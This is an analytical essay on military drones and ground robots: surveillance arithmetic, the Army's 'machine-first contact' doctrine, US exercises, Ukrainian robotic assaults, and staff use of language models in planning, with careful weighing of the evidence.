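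Heat added to the drones' problems. The temperature reached 50.5 °C at one point, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, and lithium-ion batteries performed poorly. The Bolt-M overheated if it stayed up too long, a serious fault in a machine meant to keep watch. Soldiers cooled equipment with T-shirts dipped in ice water. A larger hybrid-electric drone with water cooling worked day and night, so better engineering can solve part of the problem, though it makes the machine bigger.

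The drones did not take soldiers out of danger altogether. When a drone lost its link behind a ridge, scouts sometimes carried the antenna up a hill to restore it, and one admitted that this could reveal their position. Wiley criticizes reconnaissance companies that have no standard procedure for launching drones away from their own position, or for moving off afterwards. An enemy who sees where a drone takes off or lands knows where to shoot. In the exercise he watched, he thought several of the company's casualties were preventable, and blamed weak basic skills such as camouflage, stealth and planning. The 10th Mountain officers still think the drones are worth the risk, because losing a drone is far better than getting into a firefight.

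The Mojave evidence comes mostly from a few soldiers who were still learning to use the equipment. Teledyne FLIR, which makes the Rogue 1, disputed a complaint about delays and pointed out that operators had received little training. The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area, which made the trial more realistic but made it harder to tell whether problems came from the machines or from inexperienced users. The Army's official evaluation focused on the command network, and the evaluators had no results to share by August.

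### How many drones make one continuous watch

A soldier at an observation post can watch for hours, but a battery-powered drone has to keep landing to recharge, so a commander has to work out how many drones it takes to keep one in the air over the same place.

Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes on one charge. It takes 5 minutes to reach the area it watches and 5 minutes to return, which leaves 30 minutes of watching. It then spends 60 minutes on the ground while its battery charges and the crew prepares it, so it watches for 30 of every 100 minutes.

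If *E* is the flight time, *t* the journey each way and *T* the time on the ground, the number of drones needed is

*N* = (*E* + *T*) ÷ (*E* − 2*t*), rounded up.

Dividing each drone's 100-minute cycle by its 30 minutes on watch gives 3.33, so continuous watch takes four drones. A single drone would leave a 70-minute gap between watches, enough time for a group walking at 4 kilometres an hour to cover 4.7 kilometres.

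The next table shows that small changes have large effects. In the cold-weather rows, flight time falls to 67 per cent, in line with the battery figure from Hohenfels, while time on the ground stays the same.

| Conditions | Minutes watching per flight | Minutes in a full cycle | Drones needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 100 | 4 |
| Journey of 10 minutes each way | 20 | 100 | 5 |
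| Journey of 15 minutes each way | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Cold weather | 16.8 | 86.8 | 6 |
| Cold weather and a 10-minute journey | 6.8 | 86.8 | 13 |
| Crew swaps the battery in 5 minutes | 30 | 45 | 2 |

Distance is the biggest problem because the drone uses up its battery travelling. This weakens the claim that machines let soldiers watch from farther away. Operators who stay 15 minutes' flight behind the place they are watching are safer than they would be at 5 minutes, but they need ten drones instead of four.

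Swapping batteries reduces the number of aircraft, but the crew still needs at least four batteries if each takes an hour to charge, plus a charger that runs around the clock. Without a charger, it needs a fresh battery every half hour, or 48 a day. At that rate, the Archer team's two batteries would last one hour, and the 11 that exhausted them would last five and a half. At Fort Polk, Bell's squads charged their equipment from their trucks, which works well if the truck can stay nearby without revealing the post.

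These totals count only working drones. If 85 per cent of a fleet is waiting for parts, as in the 10th Mountain company, a unit must own 27 drones to have four that can fly. Someone must also watch the feed. Three operators on eight-hour shifts could cover a full day, though not for long if they also have to launch, repair and guard the drones. Software that lets one person fly several drones could help. It failed at Fort Polk in April, but Bell reported that one operator controlled five drones in a later trial in Montana.

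The problem is smaller than the sum suggests, because a drone can search more ground than a fixed post can see and not every approach needs constant watching. A cheap ground sensor can cue a drone only when something moves, which saves battery power and operators' time. This combination works as long as the sensor raises the alert and the weather is good enough for the drone to fly.

### Weather, jamming and people who keep quiet

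Carrier and colleagues recall the Battle of Arracourt in September 1944, when fog and bad weather limited American air reconnaissance. Scouts on the ground tracked the German tanks, and their reports helped the defenders prepare and stop the attack. Bad weather still limits drones, and an enemy can choose to move on a foggy night, though the comparison is not exact because modern drones carry thermal cameras and some fly very low.

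Jamming affects drones less predictably. In the Mojave, the opposing force's jammers distorted some drones' pictures until the operators flew them above the worst of the interference. A larger drone, the Shadow, kept its link during another jamming attempt. Some drones return automatically when they lose their link, which saves the aircraft but leaves the screening force without its view, possibly when that most helps the enemy.

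Electronic warfare equipment can cover part of the gap, because it detects enemy radio signals in any weather. Bell called a vehicle-mounted set one of his most reliable sensors, and his soldiers used it to find where Geronimo was dropping off robots. The equipment works only if the enemy transmits, however, and Bell had trained his own units to keep radio silence except when they attacked. He had to accept that a company might be out of touch for up to eight hours.

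One of his battalions moved over 17 kilometres around Geronimo without being noticed. The opposing commander realised it was there only when it began clearing an objective behind him. Another battalion similarly got two companies 22 kilometres behind Geronimo. Bell's battalion had drones overhead to help it scout, but he credited the move to disciplined, well-led infantry.

The 17-kilometre infiltration is evidence against any screen with gaps, including one made up entirely of people. Bell did not describe what Geronimo had watching those routes, and its human scouts evidently missed the infiltrators too, so the episode does not establish that a drone screen can't stop good infantry. It is still a particular problem for the sensor argument, because soldiers who keep their radios off and stay under trees defeat two kinds of sensor at once.

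Both armies in Ukraine watch the front with drones, but Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told DefenseScoop that an American force arriving in a new country would often lack the advantages Ukrainian soldiers have. Those soldiers are mostly in fixed positions, know roughly where the enemy is and do not have to carry their drones far. His point suggests that drones are better suited to watching a fixed line than to screening the flank of a moving brigade, whose operators have to pack up their antennas, batteries and chargers every few hours.

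### What else scouts do

The third premise is the weakest. Scouts on a screen also have to survive contact, fall back without losing sight of the enemy and sometimes fight. Roubideaux ranks a section's ability to break contact and keep observing above its technical skill with the drone. The drone can help the section get away, but somebody has to decide when to leave, and that decision depends on the terrain, the state of the soldiers and what the commander still needs to know.

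Parrott's example of scouts fighting comes from a 2022 Marine Corps exercise, in which an eight-man team with anti-tank weapons stopped an entire light armoured reconnaissance company in an important corridor and held it there. He calls this an anti-armour screen. Under a strict reading of doctrine, a force that holds the enemy is doing something closer to a guard, so the example does not show that a screen needs such a team. But a commander may plan a screen and find ten minutes later that he needs a guard, a harder task that scouts with missiles can attempt and an unarmed camera can't.

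Armed drones already do much of this work, but they run out. Bell estimates that a company in sustained combat would need 20 one-way attack drones a day, and a brigade 1,000 to 1,500 a week. His battalions had plenty of targets at Fort Polk, and the challenge was to make their drones last. An anti-tank team can also run out of missiles, but it can still hide and report after firing its last one.

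These objections still leave a case for reducing the number of scouts, though not for removing them entirely. Drones and sensors can do much of the routine watching and look behind the next ridge before anyone walks there, so fewer scouts can cover the same front. How many scouts a commander needs depends on the weather, the distance and how many of the drones work, so a number chosen on a good summer day will be too low on a bad winter night.

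Scouting also takes much longer to learn than assembling an attack drone, which Bell's division can teach a 19-year-old in an afternoon, and this is a reason to cut scouts slowly. In 2016 the Army asked a Stryker brigade to study whether a brigade like it could do reconnaissance and security for a division or corps. The brigade concluded that mastery takes generations to build and that an army can lose it in a decade or less. It had just spent its time learning the craft, so it may have overrated the difficulty. Still, keeping too many scouts is easier to correct than keeping too few, because an army can retrain extra scouts as drone operators within months but may have nobody left to teach new scouts if it cuts too many.

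## Making first contact with machines

Even an army that keeps its human scouts may want a machine to meet the enemy first. A good camera can watch a trench from two kilometres away, but eventually a soldier or a machine has to approach it, and the defenders may shoot. U.S. Army leaders have argued since 2023 that a machine should go first, and the Army has included a milder version of this idea in its main operations manual.

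### From a slogan to the manual

In August 2023, General James Rainey, then head of the command that planned the Army's future equipment and units, said that the Army had to offload risk onto machines and that it would be shameful if a human made first contact in combat again. He concluded, "Let's trade robots for that" (Young and Winstead, 2025, *Human-Machine Integration*). A version quoted that October had no exceptions: "We should never again trade blood for first contact" (Judson, 2023, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*). Rainey also called this a moral responsibility (U.S. Army, *Rainey*). A year later, *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) described "no blood for first contact" as the Army Secretary's goal.

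By March 2025 Rainey had changed "for" to "through". Defense One's *The Army wants AI to take physical risk off of its soldiers* (2025) quoted him as wanting "no blood through first contact". The change may have been accidental, but the new wording is more demanding. "For" suggests that nobody should die to find the enemy, while "through" suggests that nobody should die until first contact is over, so the machines have to keep fighting after they find the enemy.

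The Army published a new edition of its operations manual, FM 3-0, in the same month (Maxwell, *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*, 2025). Its instruction on contact, as quoted by the U.S. Army, is to "make contact with sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible". The Army calls this instruction an "imperative", which Small Wars Journal's *New FM 3-05 Delivers on the Promise to Streamline & Integrate* (2025) explains is something its forces must do to win at an acceptable cost. Imperatives first appeared in the previous edition, *FM 3-0 Operations* (U.S. Army, 2022), whose foreword cites lessons from the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

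The manual's instruction leaves a commander plenty of room. The word "or" allows him to send two soldiers if his robots are broken or the forest is too thick for them. Contact also includes seeing the enemy, so a drone that photographs a tank from above satisfies the instruction even if infantry later take the first shots. The slogan would rule out both, but a commander can follow the manual and still lose soldiers at first contact.

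### The first robotics platoon

Christine Wormuth, then Army Secretary, announced a programme called Human-Machine Integrated Formations to work out how soldiers and robots would fight together. The robots were to make first contact, according to the U.S. Army's *Secretary of the Army reveals service innovation transformation during AUSA*. An experimental infantry company at Fort Moore, Georgia, had already begun forming the first platoon of soldiers and robots in September 2023.

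The platoon had 18 soldiers. Four ran the headquarters, five flew reconnaissance and attack drones, and nine operated three armed ground robots and two robot dogs. The platoon advanced in three lines, with the drones in front, the ground robots behind them and the soldiers last. The soldiers learned to use the equipment in a week and mastered it, including fixing faults, in about two.

In March 2024 the platoon fought the training centre's opposing force at Fort Irwin, alongside a cavalry squadron and a parachute battalion. This was part of Project Convergence Capstone 4, an earlier event in the series that the cavalry scouts joined in 2026. Young and Winstead report that the platoon's drones destroyed entire enemy platoons before any soldier fired, and that its ground robots drew fire away from people. Their article describes the experimental unit's own experience and gives no count of kills,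 failures or losses.

The most revealing problem was that riflemen in the leading platoon often opened fire before the robots could make first contact. The plan put the robots in front, but the riflemen behind them could see the enemy and shoot. A commander who wants machines to go first therefore has to train soldiers to hold their fire, which may be harder than teaching them to drive the robots.

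The equipment had limits too. The ground robots could not go far from their operators unless a drone relayed the signal, and units had to plan their radio frequencies to stop their machines jamming one another. The robots could not move with their camera masts raised, so soldiers flew small drones ahead of them to check hidden ground.

Robots moved soldiers farther from the enemy but did not greatly reduce the number needed. Nine soldiers for five ground robots is almost two per robot, and Lacdan quotes an Army official who gives the same ratio for some systems. In a separate trial in July 2024, a cavalry troop found that two control vehicles were too few for four robotic combat vehicles, so it added a third.

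The Washington Times (2025) reported that the Army still planned to field its first such platoons by 2027, with one version for infantry and another for armoured units. Public records do not make clear whether that plan is still in place. Several leaders who championed drones have since left, including General Randy George, whom the Defense Secretary dismissed as Army chief of staff. His acting successor, General Christopher LaNeve, ordered the back-to-basics overhaul that ended the experimental drone battalion in Europe.

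That decision is poor evidence about the platoons, because the battalion was a separate experiment. *US Army to end experimental drone battalion in Europe* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army gave the unit its experimental role in November 2025, months after announcing the 2027 date. Critics, however, see a wider retreat. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution told the Wall Street Journal that any setback to George's work would be dangerous (republished by the Hindustan Times as *New Drone Unit to Be Phased Out as Hegseth’s Army Pick*).

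In October 2026, however, the acting Army Secretary ordered a new command for autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *Recap* (2026). The Army may still field robots that make first contact, either under a different name or in ordinary companies rather than special platoons. The 101st Airborne Division has already tried the second approach.

### The drone contact layer

The 101st Airborne Division held a live-fire exercise at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, on 12 March 2026. Chief Warrant Officer Page Frazier, who coordinated the exercise, claimed that the soldiers "always made first contact with a machine". They sent a small attack drone before an engineer, and a reconnaissance drone before cavalry or light infantry. *101st Airborne Division tests next-gen drones* (Lightsey, 2026) also quotes him as doubting that any other exercise had done this. Frazier was praising his own office's product,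 because he belonged to the division's robotics workshop, which builds the attack drones.

A month later, Colonel Ryan Bell's brigade from the same division used machines to open a way into a trench during the live-fire exercise that ended its rotation at Fort Polk. A breach is among the most dangerous tasks in an attack because engineers usually have to clear wire and mines within range of the defenders. Bell told a company commander to make the breach "uncontested" by the time his riflemen arrived.

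Drones attacked the defenders' sensors, jammers and firing positions, and another drone laid smoke. Drones and two ground robots then carried explosives to the obstacles, and the riflemen followed. The company used 35 drones, including 25 one-way attack drones. Bell reported that every target had been hit before the first rifleman arrived.

Bell calls this a "drone contact layer". In Wright's transcript, Bell explains that the machines go in front of his riflemen to defeat or disrupt the enemy, and the riflemen finish the fight. Bell's approach goes further than FM 3-0, which requires only that a small element make contact. It is closer to "no blood through first contact", because the machines have to win most of the fight as well as start it.

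The breach showed that a company could coordinate that many machines and explosives, which is an achievement, but it is much weaker evidence of how the method would work in combat. The company used live ammunition, so there can't have been soldiers playing the enemy in the trench, and targets do not hold fire, move to another trench or set up dummy positions. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) also relied on Bell for its account of the breach.

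A less publicised part of the same rotation is a better test, because the robots faced soldiers who could respond. Geronimo, the opposing force, tried to use its own robots to breach Bell's defences. Bell said that his defence held, even though Geronimo also launched three simulated chemical attacks. He credited early planning, which gave his battalions time to put in all their planned obstacles and more. The electronic warfare set that found Geronimo's robots also helped him work out where they would try to break through. This was only one attempt, however, and the account of it is also Bell's.

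### Where the risk goes

Supporters of machine-first contact argue that whoever meets the enemy first runs the greatest risk, and that losing a machine is less serious than losing a soldier. They also argue that contact by a machine gives the commander the information he needs, and that the army can replace the machines it loses.

The claim about risk is strongest for a breach. During exercises in autumn 2025, Bell's soldiers were walking up to obstacles with a hand-thrown grappling hook. Three weeks later, the division's workshop had built a hook that a drone could drop. A soldier who stays behind cover while a drone carries the hook is plainly safer than one who walks up to throw it.

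Ukraine has the most experience of sending machines into dangerous places. According to HuffPost Greece, President Zelensky said that robots and drones had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months and that each had saved a life. This overstates the benefit, because most soldiers who go on a dangerous mission come back. At an invented rate of one death per fifty missions, the machines would have saved about 440 lives, which would still be a powerful reason to use them. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, says more cautiously that ground robots save lives by evacuating the wounded, carrying supplies, clearing mines and, increasingly, fighting.

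The claim is weaker where both sides have many drones, because the soldier in front may no longer be the one in most danger. The enemy may use drones to reach operators who are out of rifle range. The Vanguard USA's *Army 2nd Cavalry plans drone decoys to fool enemy sensors* summarises an October 2026 talk by Colonel Timothy Price, commander of the 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany. Price said that drone control stations may be miles behind the front, and that his regiment would attack the enemy's stations with one-way attack drones. An enemy can do the same to American operators.

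Enemy machines may also make contact first. At an exercise in Hohenfels in April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers faced an opposing force that included Ukrainian drone operators. Homeland Security News Wire's *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* reports, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the Ukrainians excelled. They had more than four years of war experience, and the Americans had never trained against drones that flew and dropped weapons so persistently. A week's training may be enough to operate a robot, but it does not replace that experience.

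### What counts as a cheap loss

A machine reduces risk only if a commander is willing to lose it. Bell recalled that company commanders used to leave an older reconnaissance drone, the Raven, on the ground because it was so expensive. He wants drones that commanders treat "like ammunition, not like helicopters". At least some versions of the division's own attack drone cost about $750. Bell thinks small drones should cost less than an artillery shell.

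Bell said that the whole breach cost less than three barrages from 155-millimetre howitzers. This is hard to check because he did not say how many shells make up a barrage. At $750 each, the 35 drones would have cost $26,250. But some were larger reconnaissance drones, which cost more, though they may have flown back. The total also has to include the explosives and any damage to the two ground robots.

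It may also be the wrong comparison, because artillery can suppress a trench but engineers usually still have to clear the wire and mines. A fair test would compare the whole robotic breach with a whole conventional one, including the engineers, shells and expected casualties. The robotic version could cost several times as much in equipment and still be the better choice if it saved a few lives.

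Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, has pointed out that any robot can clear a mine by running over it, but that the Army does not want this. The Washington Times (2026) described a demonstration in which an uncrewed vehicle towed a rocket-launched explosive line up to an obstacle and fired it while a drone spread smoke. A system like this keeps soldiers out of the vehicle, but it is much larger than a $750 drone, and a commander may well be more reluctant to lose it.

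### What a commander learns when nobody shoots

Armies have long drawn fire to find an enemy. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) sets out a modern version in CSIS's *Fighting for Information*. He argues that reconnaissance should go beyond observing and force the enemy to react, by moving, transmitting or revealing important weapons, so that other units can locate and attack him. Drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target, would do what skirmishers once did ahead of an army.

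The theory depends on the enemy reacting to the robot, but he may not. An experienced defender who sees a cheap robot coming can stay hidden and wait for the soldiers. The robot then correctly reports that the wood is quiet, which badly misleads the soldiers following it.

Suppose a brigade has to check 100 woods, and enemy soldiers are hiding in 50 of them. The defenders would shoot at approaching soldiers 80 per cent of the time but at a robot only 30 per cent. These rates are invented. Assume for now that the robot has no useful camera.

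- If soldiers approach, they draw fire from 40 woods. Of the 60 quiet woods, 10 contain the enemy, or about one in six.
- If robots approach, they draw fire from 15 woods. Of the 85 quiet woods, 35 contain the enemy, or about two in five.

The robots have spared soldiers from 40 ambushes at this stage, but a robot drawing no fire is now much weaker evidence that a wood is empty. If the brigade treats the quiet woods as safe, its infantry will walk into 35 occupied ones. Sending three robots to each wood would reduce the share of quiet woods that are occupied to about one in four, provided that the defenders decided independently each time whether to fire. But a platoon ordered to hold fire will probably ignore all three robots.

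Real drones carry cameras, and some carry weapons, which makes hiding much harder. Bell's battalions flew reconnaissance drones ahead of their troops to find Geronimo, then sent attack drones after whatever the first drones found. A defender who holds fire under an armed drone may die without firing, while one who shoots at it gives away his position. This dilemma is the best reason to think machine-first contact will work.

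Machine contact does not affect every defender equally. A jammer's operator must either switch it on and risk detection or leave it off and jam nothing, so the attacker benefits either way. An infantry platoon in a cellar loses very little by keeping quiet for another hour. Machine contact is therefore likely to be better at exposing radars, jammers and air defences than at exposing well-hidden infantry, who may be the greatest danger to the soldiers following the machines.

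### Missed targets and weekly supplies

Bell gave no count of the drones that missed, lost their link or failed to explode during the breach. That count matters because a contact layer needs twice as many drones if half of them miss. The next table shows how the number of drones needed for a trench with 20 firing positions grows as the hit rate falls. The hit rates and the number of positions are invented, and the cost assumes $750 a drone.

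| Share of drones that hit | Average drones needed for 20 hits | Cost | Drones needed for a 90 per cent chance of hitting one particular machine gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 25 | $18,750 | 2 |
| 50 per cent | 40 | $30,000 | 4 |
| 30 per cent | 67 | $50,250 | 7 |
| 20 per cent | 100 | $75,000 | 11 |

Even at a 20 per cent hit rate, the drones are cheap by military standards. The last column may worry a company commander more, because one surviving machine gun can stop his riflemen. If he has seven drones for it and each has a one in five chance of hitting, there is still a 21 per cent chance that all seven will miss.

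The table also assumes that each drone succeeds or fails independently, which is optimistic. A jammer on the right frequency may stop all of them at once, and then launching more doesn't help. Bell's company attacked the jammers first for this reason. His division had also worked with MIT Lincoln Laboratory on guidance that lets a drone finish its attack after it loses its operator's signal, because drones flying behind trees at Fort Campbell kept losing the signal. That guidance doesn't help a drone that loses the signal before the operator has chosen a target.

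Bell's estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 one-way attack drones a week for a brigade would supply seven to eleven companies fighting every day, each using its daily allotment of 20. He based the estimate on one rotation and his own judgement, and he was urging manufacturers to produce more. The breach alone used more of these drones than one company's daily allotment.

At the rates Bell estimates, the 228 that his brigade took to Fort Polk would have lasted one to one and a half days. A soldier in the division's workshop can build about two a day, so supplying one brigade would take 72 to 108 soldiers working seven days a week. Bell says that the division cannot produce them on that scale and that industry must.

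The national plans are larger. *Drone Dominance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to spend $1 billion over two years on more than 200,000 one-way attack drones. Each would cost nearly $5,000, more than six times the price of the division's own. If ten brigades used drones at Bell's rate, 200,000 would last 13 to 20 weeks. The Army separately aims to produce millions within two or three years, and the Pentagon has requested about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, as Military Times reports. If these plans succeed, the claim that an army can replace its machines will look much stronger.

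The drones would still have to reach the front, and Bell expects an enemy to attack American supplies from the port to the foxhole. If deliveries stop for three days, a company that has learned to attack behind 20 drones a day has to wait or attack without them. He prepared for this by making units do their first live-fire exercises without their digital systems. Any army that adopts the contact layer needs similar practice, because otherwise its soldiers may first meet an enemy in person when the drones run out.

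### Giving away the attack, and faking one

Defenders who see dozens of drones over one stretch of trench know where to expect the assault. Artillery has the same drawback, but robots can alert them earlier if the robots' radio links are active while soldiers unload them. Geronimo's failed breach is a clear example.

Suppose the machines begin work 30 minutes before the riflemen reach the trench, and the defender's reserve is 20 minutes away. If the defender recognises the real breach after 5 minutes, his reserve arrives 5 minutes before the riflemen. If he does not recognise it until minute 20, the reserve arrives 10 minutes after them. The attacker could try to speed up the machines, or could make the defender unsure which breach is real.

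Price proposes the second. His regiment would put decoy transmitters on ground robots and send them to a false breach point to draw the enemy's attention and weapons away from the real one. It would also fly cheap drones into enemy territory to make the enemy switch on its radars and jammers, so that higher headquarters could target them. *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the Army is coming to see deception as a primary task for uncrewed systems.

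A robot that the enemy destroys at a false breach has done its job as a decoy, whereas losing it at the real breach may leave the mines in place. The deception can also work if the defender holds fire, because he may still have moved his reserve to the wrong place. Machines suit this work because a commander would need a very good reason to use soldiers as bait where he doesn't intend to advance.

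Price was describing concepts, however, not trial results. A defender who learns that the Americans use decoys may wait for infantry to appear before moving anything. The decoys must therefore look and sound like a real breach, which may take many of the drones that the real breach needs. The defender can also build dummy positions. An attacker who uses up 25 drones on empty bunkers has no more reason than before to call the breach uncontested.

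### A Chinese exercise

The Chinese army has practised a similar sequence in a mock town with tall buildings, narrow streets, wire and fortified positions. Small drones, ground vehicles and robot dogs first scouted areas that commanders considered too dangerous for human scouts. Attack drones and ground robots with explosives then led the breach, while loitering munitions hit the defences from above. A tracked robot with a machine gun, rockets and an anti-tank missile supported the advancing infantry, according to HuffPost Greece, which drew on Greek state broadcaster ERT, CNN and Reuters.

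Liang Jiaying, a soldier from the unit, gave much the same reasons as Bell. He said breaking through the outer defences had always been the hardest part of an attack and the one with the heaviest losses, and cheap uncrewed systems could now open the way and greatly reduce casualties. Both armies have studied the war in Ukraine and may have copied the same ideas, including any mistakes, so the similarity does not prove that the method works.

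The exercises differed after the breach. Bell wanted his riflemen to finish a fight that the drones had nearly won. In the Chinese exercise, robots kept fighting inside the town, moving around the flanks and firing to suppress defenders while armed drones watched from above. Buildings block radio signals and hide people, which makes this harder than clearing an open trench. The published account includes no failure rate, no count of machines lost and no sign that defenders were free to fight back.

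## Decisive action and the tasks kept for soldiers

After Bell's machines had finished at Fort Polk, his riflemen still had to enter the trench. "Decisive action" covers three tasks that call for different abilities: deciding to commit the main body, assaulting, and holding what the assault takes. A language model may help a headquarters choose where to attack but can't clear a bunker, and a robot loaded with explosives can destroy the bunker but can't stay to guard the position.

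### Deciding to commit the main body

A U.S. Army brigade staff plans in seven steps. They include mission analysis, in which the staff works out what its orders require; course-of-action development, in which it invents possible plans; and wargaming, in which it plays those plans against the enemy's likely replies. Bell's brigade loaded language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with Army doctrine and its own document formats, and his staff sections built their own bots. Three captains on the staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, describe five uses in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute:

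- searching the division's order for tasks, limits and deadlines
- drafting the mission analysis
- turning a spoken plan into a written order
- drafting timelines and other planning documents, and keeping them consistent as the plan changed
- asking awkward questions about the plan, such as what happens to the artillery support if the main attack breaches 30 minutes early

The captains think the spoken plan mattered most. Their lead planner stood at a map and talked through a defence for about 20 minutes while software transcribed him. Half an hour later the staff had a first draft of the brigade's order in the correct format. The staff produced three complete orders during the exercise, each in about 23 hours. Bell told reporters, in Wright's transcript, that the time saved let his staff wargame for a little over four hours on average. The captains believe most brigades are slower, but no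 second staff did the same work without the software for comparison.

The staff kept six tasks for people: developing courses of action, setting the commander's intent, choosing which part of the operation would be decisive, accepting risk, authorizing fire and signing the order.

Bell and his captains give different reasons for this. Bell said that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" and so make poor planners. The captains argue that command responsibility belongs to an officer and cannot pass to a machine. Models that read terrain better could remove Bell's objection and allow a machine to take over the task, but the captains' objection would remain.

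However, the captains' argument about responsibility justifies keeping only the decision for a person, which is less than they want. A commander who picks one of three plans that a machine wrote is still responsible for his choice, just as he is when a major wrote them. Whether a machine should write the plans depends on whether its plans are any good, and on whether seeing them first stops the staff from thinking of better ones.

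The captains' own records partly support Bell. The software sometimes inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that units use to coordinate their movement, and it got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. It also invented control measures. Section chiefs caught these errors. On the open flank described earlier, the brigade commander had five minutes to spare, so a 30-minute error would have been six times his margin. But the staff never asked the software to develop a course of action, so these errors are only indirect evidence of how well it would have done that task.

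Instructors at the Army's staff college worked around a similar weakness by laying a lettered and numbered grid over the map so that the model could reason about positions, Small Wars Journal reported. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes using models there to analyse courses of action, which Bell also considers useful. Students at the Marine Corps' staff college used a language model more in mission analysis than in later steps, according to War on the Rocks, though that shows their preference rather than the model's ability.

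The main evidence on the other side is older. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) had language models generate courses of action for the Army Research Laboratory and reported in *COA-GPT* that the models did so quickly and well. They tested the plans in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II, whose map is far simpler than a Louisiana forest. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) notes that AI experts and some officers often promote using AI to generate courses of action. A fair test would give a staff and a model the same mission, then have the opposing force fight both plans without knowing who wrote them. Bell's brigade did not try this, and his verdict on the tools of April 2026 may not apply to later ones.

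The captains also worked on an unclassified network with a good connection. If an enemy cuts the connection, staffs lose the drafting software, so the captains want them to rehearse planning without it.

### The assault

Bell's trench had no defenders who could shoot back, but Ukraine has used robots against positions that did. The best-known example is an attack by the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields* describes video of small remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying 66 pounds (30 kilograms) of explosives, driving towards a Russian position. An aerial drone dropped a bomb, and one of the vehicles rushed in and exploded. A cardboard sign offering surrender then appeared above the trench, and two Russian soldiers walked out and were taken prisoner.

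In a statement quoted in Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*, the brigade said that it had used "no infantry" and lost nobody, and that Ukrainian forces had since secured the fortifications and surrounding tree lines. According to The Insider's *Robots in arms*, infantry groups waited about five kilometres away during the attack and then took over the position without firing. The "no infantry" claim is therefore fair for the assault but misleading for the operation as a whole.

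The video is good evidence of the surrender, but the claim to a historical first is weaker. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, in *'Robots don't bleed'*, call it hard to corroborate, and there are also competing claims. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, credits Khartiia, a National Guard formation, with the first fully robotic operation, in late 2024. President Zelensky announced another first in April 2026, when he said that drones and ground robots had taken a position and that its defenders had surrendered (Euromaidan Press, *No infantry*, 2026).

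The next table compares four assaults. Details of Khartiia's first attack come from Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, and details of the most recent come from Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026).

| Assault | What the machines did | What soldiers did afterwards | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | About 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots attacked | Entered to secure the position and found Russian dead | Khartiia; journalists watched footage that Ukraine supplied |
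| Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | Drones and explosive robots attacked until two defenders surrendered | Took the prisoners and occupied the position | The 3rd Assault Brigade, with video |
| Kupiansk, February 2026 | Armed and explosive robots attacked positions held by about ten Russians | Could occupy the cleared positions | Khartiia |
| Near Lyman, October 2026 | 28 ground robots reportedly advanced | Unknown | Russian sources, who say drones stopped the attack; no Ukrainian confirmation by 6 November |

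People controlled these machines from a distance. Khartiia pointed out that dozens of planners, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists supported the Kupiansk attack (UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots*). Most ground robots in the war are remotely operated, and their autonomous functions tend to be narrow, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine*. Mykola Zinkevych, who commanded the 2025 attack, told Kottasová and colleagues that a human must always make the final decision, because he doubts that AI can tell friend from foe.

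The Lyman report deserves caution, since the Russians have every reason to boast about a failed robot attack. If its details are right, 18 of the 28 vehicles each carried two single-shot rocket launchers, for a total of 36 rockets, and eight others carried explosives and could attack only once. A force like that can hit a position very hard for a few minutes, but then it has little left to fight with.

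The largest offensive test of robots so far is Operation Vivaldi, a Ukrainian campaign around Lyman that ended in October 2026. The Ukrainian commander claimed to have retaken 277 square kilometres. Robots breached obstacles, shelled positions with grenade launchers, protected flanks and evacuated casualties, and heavy drones carried some of the robots behind Russian lines. *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) finds that the robots supported rather than replaced infantry in a conventional combined attack. Ryan has argued for military robots since 2018, so he had little reason to understate what they did alone.

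Machines may be able to carry out an entire raid, because a raiding force does not have to stay afterwards. In August 2024 Ukrainian commandos crossed the Black Sea to the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, fought and withdrew. Bidochko reports that in July 2026 an uncrewed boat landed a robot with a machine gun there, and the robot engaged targets on shore. The robot had AI-assisted targeting, but the account does not establish how much of the shooting it did without an operator.

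### Holding what the assault takes

The U.S. Army distinguishes between seizing, retaining and controlling ground. A unit seizes ground when it takes possession of it by force, and retains ground when it keeps the enemy from occupying or using it. A unit can control an area without occupying it, provided that its weapons stop the enemy from using the area, and this is the task robots have come closest to performing.

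The famous case is the Droid TW 12.7, a ground vehicle with a heavy machine gun, which reportedly held a Ukrainian position alone for 45 days in 2025. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* (2025) traces the claim to an interview that the unit's commander, again Zinkevych, gave to DevDroid, the robot's maker. The Third Army Corps, which includes his brigade, repeated it (UNN's *A ground drone of the Third Army Corps held a position*). These accounts all come from the unit or the manufacturer, and no independent observer has confirmed them.

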